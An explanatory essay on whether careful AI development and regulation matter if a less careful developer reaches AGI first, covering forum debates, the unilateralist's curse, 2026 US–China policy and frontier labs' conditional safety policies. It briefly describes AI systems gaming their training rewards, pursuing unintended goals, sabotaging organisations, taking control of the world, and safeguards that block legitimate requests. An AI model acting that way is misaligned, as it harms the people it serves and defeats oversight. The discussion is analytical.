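# Whether AI safety work and regulation are pointless if a less careful developer will build advanced AI first

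## The argument and the background it needs

Many people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous want researchers to work out how to make it safe and governments to regulate the companies that build it. A common objection is that neither will help, because somebody less careful will build the dangerous version first. Even if researchers find a way to build a safe AI, or one country passes a law that makes its companies slow down, the objection goes, another developer won't take the same care. That developer could be a company that wants the money, another country's army, or a person with a warehouse full of computer chips. On this view, skipping the safety checks lets that developer finish first, and after that it makes no difference how careful everyone else was.

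People were having this argument on internet forums by 2008, and it has since reached governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts the Trump administration among the critics of AI regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

### What the words mean

The advanced AI in this argument is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, matches people in only one domain. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) add that an AGI would also cope with domains that are new to it. Writers set different standards for AGI. Rendall and his co-authors compare it with the most competent humans, and they mention that a few people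 think it already exists.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. An older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. People often start an argument about AGI and end up talking about superintelligence, partly because many of them expect the step from one to the other to be short.

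Carelessness matters because an AI system can end up with goals that its makers didn't choose. Developers train current systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things and the training process rewards results that look right. The reward is a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Good behaviour in training doesn't show that a system has the intended goals, since many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. As Rendall and colleagues explain, the main worry is that a system with unintended goals would harm people as a by-product of pursuing something else, for example by consuming resources that they need, even if it isn't hostile to anyone. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

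Most of this work used to be called *Friendly AI*. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the problem at length, used the term for advanced AI systems that benefit humans and don't harm them. Some writers reserved the name for his own design, in which the system derives all its other goals from the top goal of benefiting humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore chose "safe AGI" as the general term in their December 2014 survey, though they kept "friendly AI" as a keyword. In the same year Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. By September 2022 Sotala had added a notice to the top of his old list of answers, *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, saying that nobody even used the term "Friendly AI" any more.

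What the field studied changed along with its name. Yudkowsky had worried that neural networks were opaque, and that the field would end up with powerful, mature techniques that nobody could use to build a Friendly AI. Neural networks became the dominant approach anyway, and alignment researchers now spend much of their time on them. The aim also shifted slightly. A Friendly AI had to be good for humanity, whereas an aligned one does what its designers intend, so a dictator's perfectly obedient system would be aligned but not Friendly. Apart from that difference, "Friendly AI work" in old forum posts can mostly be read as "alignment research".

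*Safety cost*, often called the alignment tax, is the extra time, money or lost capability that a developer accepts to make a system safe. Sotala gives the example of two competing corporations or nations, each with an AI that only gives advice. One side keeps people making every decision. The other lets its AI decide and can then react much faster, so the cautious side's safety cost is its slower reactions.

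Some smaller disadvantages of safety measures are already visible in commercial products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Fable's safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests, which inconveniences customers in a way that a less careful competitor could avoid. Anthropic says this happens about 55 percent less often than before, a figure repeated in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

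### Why anyone cares who is first

People who worry about which developer reaches AGI first think a lot could happen before the second one does, even if the gap is only a month, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. If little happened in that time, the order would hardly matter.

Let *h* be the share of development work that still needs people, and suppose that machines do the rest instantly. Development then goes at most 1/*h* times as fast as it did when people did everything, so the limit is twice as fast if *h* is one half and a hundred times as fast if *h* is one hundredth. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that this could give a false sense of security, since automating the first half of the work changes the pace rather little and most of the acceleration comes at the end. According to the Macedonian news report *Anthropic шокираше* (Denar.mk), the independent AI evaluator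 METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's internal models roughly double the speed of the company's AI progress, with many uncertainties.

In an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway version of this process, an AGI designs a smarter AGI, which designs a smarter one still. Faster hardware could have a similar effect, as could enough cheap computers to run thousands or millions of copies of a new AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a *hard takeoff* if an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, and a *soft takeoff* if its rise is slow enough for people to keep intervening.

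Some writers think that in a hard takeoff, whoever controlled the first superintelligence could take over the world, or at least stop anyone else from building a second. If nobody controlled it, the superintelligence itself could do the same, and a careful project two years from finishing would be too late to influence the outcome. In a soft takeoff, many developers' AGIs would exist at the same time. Being first would matter less, but a few safe systems would not be enough, because the systems with the least regard for human values might outcompete the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore want any proposal to include a way to make nearly all AGIs safe, or to keep the unsafe ones from doing much harm.

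Analysts disagree about how much a developer would gain by being first. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a rival's nuclear weapons even against a superintelligence, and others expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

### Three conclusions from one belief

People who believe a less careful developer will probably build advanced AI first draw at least three different conclusions from this, and it helps to know which one is under discussion.

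One is that safety research is pointless. A method for building safe AI does nothing unless the person who builds the AI uses it. Sotala imagines that feeding an AI a piece of "electronic cheese" would guarantee its Friendliness, and remarks that this would be no help if nobody cared enough to supply the cheese, or if the cheese cost too much in lost performance. Sooner or later somebody would leave it out. (Sotala was not giving up on Friendly AI. He was answering the suggestion that AIs which only give advice would make it unnecessary.)

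Another is that regulation is pointless, because a rule slows down only the developers it applies to. Some rules would apply to more developers than others. Among the early proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy collected, Yampolskiy himself wanted review boards for AGI research like those that oversee medical studies, and the American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid dangerous projects. Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty that would require states to regulate a line of research, or temporarily ban it, once a body of experts found reasonable cause for concern. A national board has no authority over a laboratory abroad, but a treaty could cover that laboratory if its country signed.

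Someone can reject regulation and still think safety research is worthwhile. The legal scholar John McGinnis, for example, thought that the government should leave AGI development unregulated but fund projects that aim at safe AGI.

The remaining conclusion is that careful developers should hurry, because if somebody is going to be first, it is better that they take precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended in June 2024 that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly for safety. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. In the same year, as Rendall and colleagues recount, a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

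Aschenbrenner's reason for hurrying makes sense only if alignment work is worth something, because the lead is supposed to provide time for that work. So a person who thinks safety research is useless can't also use his case for speed, even though arguments for both views can start from "they'll build it anyway."

### Who the less careful developer might be

A "less careful" developer is any person, company or state that would build advanced AI with weaker precautions than the developer it is being compared with. It need not be malicious or even unusually reckless. Suppose ten laboratories honestly estimate how dangerous a certain system would be, and each builds it if its own estimate is low enough. The laboratory that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to build the system, even if the other nine were right to hold back. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*.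 There are many potential developers of this kind. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The man with the warehouse of chips represents a lone individual or small group, and he depends on AGI becoming cheap to build. Sotala expected falling computer prices to bring it within reach of small groups, and Rendall and his co-authors think better algorithms will probably do so in the long run. An inspector would have to find him before inspecting him. He signs no treaties and has no reputation or share price to protect. But he can read any published safety research, and he starts with far fewer resources than the projects he is supposed to beat.

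A rival company is much easier to find. It has offices, investors, and staff who may have worked for its competitors, and if both firms operate in the same country, the same law can bind them. The pressure on it to be careless is mostly commercial. Sotala described how investors who have heard only about the promise of AI might press researchers to go faster and, if the researchers refuse, hire others who know less about the risks.

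When the rival is a state, no authority above both sides can impose a common rule. The two sides can only bargain, make treaties or threaten each other, and it is unclear whether each could check that the other was keeping to a treaty. Unlike a company, a state can also go to war over the outcome. In American debate the rival state is nearly always China, though Rendall and his co-authors doubt that it is racing towards superintelligence at all.

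These kinds of rival can overlap. A Chinese company is beyond the reach of American regulators but not of Chinese ones, so whether it counts as a rival company or as part of a rival state depends on how closely the Chinese government directs it.

### Who trains frontier models at the end of 2026

A *frontier developer* is one of the few organisations that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can all reasonably be called frontier developers. Other companies, most of them Chinese, have models that rank lower, and the cutoff is partly a matter of judgment.

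| Developer | Country | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder |
| SpaceXAI | United States | Grok 4.7 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
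| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo V2.6 Flash |

Who is ahead depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave the top five places to Anthropic and OpenAI on 27 October, with Google next and the best *open-weight* model 12 points behind the leader. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.)

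The order was quite different on Arena, a website where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google in the first three places of the general list for the week of 23 to 29 November, Meta in fourth and Anthropic in the next six. OpenAI is not in the top ten, and the highest-ranked Chinese model is 22nd. On Arena's list for front-end web development, Anthropic is first and Alibaba is ninth. IT之家 warns that these votes measure what users like, which is not quite the same as what the models can do.

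All eleven developers in the table are companies. A small group could download and build on some of their models, including DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, but none of the November releases that TecAdmin lists from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba is open-weight.

The rankings also go out of date quickly. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 12 models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, which brought their total for the year to 44 (*एआई की रेस हुई तेज*, 2026). OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* records that the company started three new model families between April and early September, the last of them GPT-6. By mid-November, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2.

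## The case that the careless will win and careful work is wasted

People who say "they'll build it anyway" usually leave out several steps. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone less careful will build AGI first, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first settles the outcome for everybody.
3. Careful research will not reach that developer.
4. Rules will not bind that developer.

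Safety research may not influence a developer who never reads it, decides that the precautions cost too much, or has built a kind of system that the research doesn't cover.

The case against safety research depends on premises 1, 2 and 3. If all three are true, the only AI that matters comes from a developer who uses none of the research. If any one is false, the research could still do some good. A careful developer who finished first could use it. If being first didn't settle the outcome, a safe system that arrived second could still help. And if the careless developer would adopt a safety method published by someone else, it would matter much less who finished first. This case doesn't need premise 4, because safety research could be useful or useless in a world with no AI laws.

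The case against regulation depends on premises 1, 2 and 4. A law that bound the less careful developer could force it to take precautions, or delay it until a more careful developer overtook it. The case doesn't need premise 3, because a developer with no interest in safety research may still have to obey an inspector.

Both arguments are valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. But "pointless" is a strong conclusion that requires a lot of confidence in the premises. Someone who gives premises 1, 2 and 3 an 80 percent chance each, and treats them as independent, should give only a 51 percent chance that all three are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). That leaves almost an even chance that safety research has some way to make a difference. The premises probably aren't independent, because a developer in a great hurry is more likely both to finish first and to ignore safety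 research. This would raise the chance that all three are true above 51 percent, but never above 80 percent.

### Bans on nanotechnology

The case against regulation is older than the current worry about AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He expected them to cure diseases and make goods very cheaply. He also thought a state could use them to conquer its neighbours, and that self-copying machines could destroy all life if they escaped. So he considered whether people should try to stop the research.

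Drexler concluded that they couldn't. Chemists, biotechnologists and computer engineers were all working towards these machines, and each step would make money, help patients or give an army an advantage, so there was no obvious place to stop. Campaigners in a democracy might persuade their own government but would have little influence on a dictatorship. He therefore thought a campaign that mostly succeeded would be worse than one that failed, because the democracies would stop and the dictatorships would carry on. He had little hope for a worldwide ban either, since researchers could work in small laboratories that inspectors would struggle to find. He wanted the democracies to cooperate, stay ahead and use their lead to build defences.

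Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reached the opposite conclusion in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics frightened him because, unlike nuclear weapons, they wouldn't require rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous damage. Joy called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop pursuing the most dangerous kinds of knowledge.

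The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, replied that broad relinquishment would require something like a totalitarian government. Even then, he argued, a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it without oversight and end up with most of the expertise. He did support a narrower agreement not to build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment.

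Joy and Kurzweil agreed that many small groups might one day be able to do terrible things. Joy thought this made it urgent to restrict the relevant knowledge, while Kurzweil thought it made restriction unworkable. So the decision whether to regulate depends on how easily careless developers could hide, as well as on how many there might be.

Joy's favourite precedent was biological weapons, and the history gives some support to each man. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries. The Soviet Union then joined the 1972 treaty that banned them, but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. This is a strong example of a rule that failed to bind the least careful party. But the Soviet programme didn't settle the Cold War, and the United States had given up rather little, since it still had nuclear weapons. Showing that the rule was pointless would require both premise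 4, which was true in this case, and premise 2, which was false.

Kurzweil's point about the underground also applies only partly to AI. A hidden laboratory can grow bacteria, but the data centres needed to train a frontier model with 2026 methods would be much harder to hide. A state that wanted to protect its own project could still refuse inspections.

### Legg's objection to waiting

Sotala applied similar reasoning to AI in 2007, when he predicted that somebody would eventually choose not to handicap their own AI. He expected most funders to prefer the unrestricted AI because it would be more useful, and expected it to dominate the harmless ones. His argument supports premise 1, because money goes to the developer who leaves out the restriction, and premise 2, because the stronger system wins.

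However, this reasoning applies only to precautions that make an AI weaker. Sotala himself wanted designers to give an AI good goals from the start, and he didn't regard this as a handicap. He compared such goals to parents' love for their children, which parents didn't choose and don't want to remove. If a designer could instil good goals without losing much capability, a careless developer would gain little by skipping that step.

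The argument came up again in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where Yudkowsky (2008) explained why he had stopped trying to build an AGI. In late 2002 he realised that carrying out his early proposals would have been disastrous, and he decided not to proceed until he knew that it was safe. He wrote that when Friendly AI came up, other AGI researchers tended to warn that projects with no interest in safety would overtake anyone who delayed. He used to say such things himself, until he decided that beating a rival doesn't help someone who can't build a safe AI.

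Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments. As he understood it, Yudkowsky meant to find an extremely robust solution to the Friendly AI problem before building a powerful AGI. Legg called this risky because Yudkowsky would probably miss important things without a concrete AGI design to study. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to be first.

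Yudkowsky answered that the two problems weren't separate, because Friendly AI research was itself a kind of AGI research in which the researcher had already ruled out many unstable designs. Legg said that this didn't change his point. Yudkowsky's team was one small group among many around the world, and it was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg concluded that if the group wouldn't build AGI first, its work was "unlikely to affect the future of humanity."

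Besides slowness, that conclusion requires that the first AGI settles the outcome and that whoever builds it makes no use of Yudkowsky's work. Legg said the first powerful AGI was likely to be the one that mattered. He also had some evidence that its builders would ignore safety, since most of the AI researchers he talked to about AGI safety thought the idea was nuts, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. This is one man's impression of the field in 2008. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all employed alignment researchers, although a company can employ them without following their advice.

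Legg thought some safety work was worthwhile. He summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", and said he would rather somebody switched on a machine that would probably kill everyone than one that almost certainly would. But he doubted the value of a provably safe design that nobody would finish in time. So he accepted something close to premises 1 and 2, and used them to argue for safety research aimed at whatever system was likely to come first.

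In the same thread, a commenter called pdf23ds replied that if Legg was right about who would be first, "we're all doomed." Another, Alex U, worried that demanding perfect safety might keep careful researchers theorising until some "heedless party" went ahead without them. This worry is easier to defend than the claim that all safety research is useless, because it is an objection only to waiting for certainty. In about 2010, a commenter called Kingreaper pointed out that if one group solved Friendliness while another was finishing an AGI, somebody might be able to combine the two. Legg did not address this possibility in his 2008 argument.

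Tim Tyler, agreeing with Legg, wrote the best-known sentence in the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, also in about 2010. He said that the race "doesn't usually go to the most cautious." He is probably right, since extra checks take time, but his claim is much weaker than premise 1. The winner among ten developers could be the second most cautious, and could be careful enough. Tyler wasn't especially alarmed by the prospect, and in other comments he called the idea that machines would turn against society and destroy civilisation pretty "out there".

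### Why one careless group may be enough

A stronger argument for premise 1 comes from the unilateralist's curse, in which the group that most underestimates a danger decides for everybody. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed it in a 2016 paper, and a small calculation shows how strong the effect can be.

Suppose a project is unsafe, ten groups could carry it out, and each group has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as safe. Each group therefore has a 90 percent chance of holding back. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which leaves about a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. With *n* groups that each make the mistake with probability *p*, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

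| Groups able to proceed | If each has a 10% chance of misjudging | If each has a 2% chance of misjudging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 72 | more than 99.9% | 77% |

The last row uses the 2020 count of AGI projects around the world, which overstates the danger because many of those projects had no realistic chance of building AGI. Still, even with a modest error rate, at least one error becomes nearly certain once enough groups are able to build AGI. Competition could make things worse by giving developers a reason to take risks knowingly, a possibility that Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman explored in a separate model.

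This result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone proceeded would stay at 10 percent however many groups there were. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, since their staff read many of the same papers and run similar tests.

The curse also counts against the claim that safety research is wasted. If better evidence about the danger cut each group's error rate from 10 percent to 2 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten groups went ahead would fall from 65 percent to 18 percent. The groups that go ahead in this model are mistaken and would change their minds if somebody showed them why. Premise 3 is more plausible for a developer who understands the risk and accepts it anyway.

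Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that groups in this position share their evidence and give weight to one another's judgment, for example by agreeing to do what the majority thinks best. They didn't tell the cautious groups to give up or to hurry. A group that followed this advice would sometimes hold back from a project it believed to be safe. Such an agreement is much easier to arrange among ten laboratories that talk to each other than among rivals who suspect each other of cheating.

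### The argument in Washington in September 2026

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk broadly agreed, but President Trump did not. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins," which is a short statement of premise 2.

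Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, warned that "China will overlap" the United States if the government starts to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later, he ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China", which he said would have serious consequences for national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). He said companies that wanted to slow down could do so themselves and didn't need the government to tell them.

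Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put the case most starkly on 8 September, before Amodei's essay appeared. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said at an event held by the news site Breitbart, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He indicated that even the large American defence budget wouldn't protect the country. A week later he told a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

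These officials made a somewhat different argument from the commenters of 2008. They thought the United States was ahead and would stay ahead unless it slowed itself down, so they replaced premise 1 with the conditional claim that China will be first if the United States slows down. That would make regulation harmful, which is worse than pointless. But this argument works only if American policy can change who wins, so someone who thinks the careless will win whatever anyone does can't use it.

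The officials also said less about carelessness than about who would hold the power. Someone could share Bessent's fear of a Chinese victory and still think Chinese laboratories are as careful as American ones. That person would fear what the Chinese government might do with an AI that worked as intended.

The three men did not reject every kind of rule. In the same remarks to Reuters, Johnson called for independent auditors and for transparency from AI developers, though he rejected a transnational regulator. He expected Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, to "make commitments to one another." Bessent also objected to regulation for a reason unrelated to China, because he didn't want the large laboratories to capture the regulators and stop competition. But according to Yeni Şafak, he described keeping advanced chips away from other countries as very important. Someone who supports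 chip controls for that purpose must think that at least one kind of American rule can hold back a foreign developer.

On 20 September Bessent went further and proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, says the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing hadn't yet said whether it would accept. The United States announced an incident channel with China on 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi. An alert system doesn't limit what anyone may build, so it is weak evidence that the two countries could agree on a slowdown. But proposing one shows that the administration thought some commitments from China were worth having.

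Observers in China were just as suspicious of the Americans. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms expert Ma Jihua, who thought no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said that Americans always expect other countries to treat them as Americans would treat others. The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed the talk of slowing down as fearmongering.

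Amodei had the same worry from the other side. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will do it too. So the belief that a rival won't stop can help make it true. If Washington keeps going because it expects Beijing to, Beijing can point to Washington and do the same, even if both would have preferred to stop. Neither government's confidence that the other won't stop is good evidence that an agreement is impossible, because each would have a reason to sound confident whether or not one was possible.

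### Which premises are facts

Premise 2, that whoever builds advanced AI first settles the outcome, is a factual claim about the future, and people may be badly wrong about it. Whether it is true depends more on how quickly AI systems can improve each other and how much power a short lead would give than on what people decide to do.

The other three premises combine facts with assumptions about what people can change. Analysts can try to measure how far behind the less careful developers are, but the claim that they will finish first "whatever we do" is an assumption. Researchers could find out which developers use published safety methods today, but a reluctant developer might use a cheaper method if somebody invented one. American law doesn't apply to Chinese laboratories, but whether a treaty could cover them depends on what the two governments are willing to sign and enforce.

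The strength of this argument also depends on who is deciding what to do. A graduate student choosing a research topic has almost no influence over which country or company builds AGI first and can reasonably treat the order as fixed, but the American and Chinese governments can't, because their decisions help determine it.

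## The case that careful developers should stay in front

Some people who expect a careless developer to build dangerous AI conclude that careful developers should keep building it too and try to stay ahead. A developer with a lead can use part of that time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would. A company with a frontier model can also study the newest systems directly, show competitors that particular precautions are affordable, and expect governments to listen to it. Anthropic has defended this position in unusual detail, mostly while explaining why it stopped promising to pause.

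### What Anthropic used to promise

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about which precautions it needs before training or releasing a model with a given dangerous ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar.

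Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, 2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic tested its models for certain abilities, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. If a model had such an ability, or Anthropic couldn't show that it didn't, the model needed stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights (its trained parameters). Anthropic wrote that if a new model in training became as capable as one that needed this protection, and the security wasn't ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented" it.

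In a footnote, Anthropic says it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this puts the world at serious risk. The reasoning is that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

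This exception had broadened over the years. Williams and Freund point out that in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it covered any developer that crossed a threshold without equivalent precautions. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its discussion of rivals' behaviour from the footnotes to the introduction.

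### What it promises now

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the general commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to work on safety while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but dropped the commitment because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

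The new policy separates the measures Anthropic expects to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry-wide measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| If AI systems could... | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
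| help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend its protections to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument about well-funded teams, probably with security that could resist theft by a state |
| sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Publish its assessment of the risk | Make a strong argument that the systems won't do this |
| do or greatly speed up the work of a large, top-class research team | Attempt ambitious security projects, log its AI development and publish the results | Make a strong argument that neither states, nor malicious employees, nor the AI systems themselves will cause a catastrophe |

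The two columns differ most in the last two rows. Anthropic could carry out its own plan in full and still release a model it considered dangerous, as long as it published its reasons. If one of its reasons is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it has to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body the company consults about the policy, must also approve the decision.

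Anthropic's plans are modest by comparison, but it has carried some of them out. One goal was to find ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic both sets these goals and judges whether it has met them.

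Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could do the work of a large research team. If it has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will hold back until its own are as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries people who say "they'll build it anyway."

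In April, Anthropic (2026) added a sentence clarifying that it is still free to pause even when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* doesn't require it to. Version 3.4 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, repeats the explanation about competitors almost word for word.

### Why its authors thought a promise to pause was a mistake

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

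Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says he never wanted them to make careful companies slow down while others carried on, though he accepts that Anthropic let people think so. Part of his case is practical. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and the old rules would then have required security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without halting development, perhaps for years. He also thought the old rules made honest assessment harder. A finding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced the company to stop, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. (He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.)

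Karnofsky's argument against a lone pause is mostly about how other people would react. A company can be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped everything at such a point would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

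Karnofsky also denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone held back but each is tempted to go ahead. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by the leader as an opportunity. He allows that pausing alone might be right one day, perhaps to raise the alarm, but he doesn't think he can describe the right circumstances well enough in advance to promise a pause.

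This is a good argument against tying a pause to a fixed threshold years ahead. It is less clear why a careful company has to be in front. Karnofsky answers that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, because nobody can accuse it of trying to escape defeat. That seems right, although the leader also has the most to lose by proposing one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi recounts that one critic's complaints about Anthropic included the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place."

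Amodei's strategy doesn't obviously depend on being first. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible so that customers, journalists and job candidates push other companies to copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company can do this from second place, as Amodei admits, and that Anthropic's presence at the front also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence. A company does need good models for anyone to care how it makes them, so it has a reason to be near the front, but it doesn't need to lead.

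Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they think was best. They had never expected Anthropic to pause.

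Even so, they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing one in breach of a public promise would have caused a scandal, but a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release probably won't. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

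### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes its precautions depend on its rivals. When it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, admit publicly that it was lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival.

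Google DeepMind went further in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Unlike OpenAI's clause, this would let Google decline to adopt a precaution before any rival had released something dangerous.

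Google revised its framework later in 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the exact wording may not last. But all three leading companies have at some point reserved the right to take fewer precautions because of what others do. If each of them uses that right, one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would limit how far its own standards fell, but if the rival were very careless, they could still fall well below their current level.

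### The pauses of 2026

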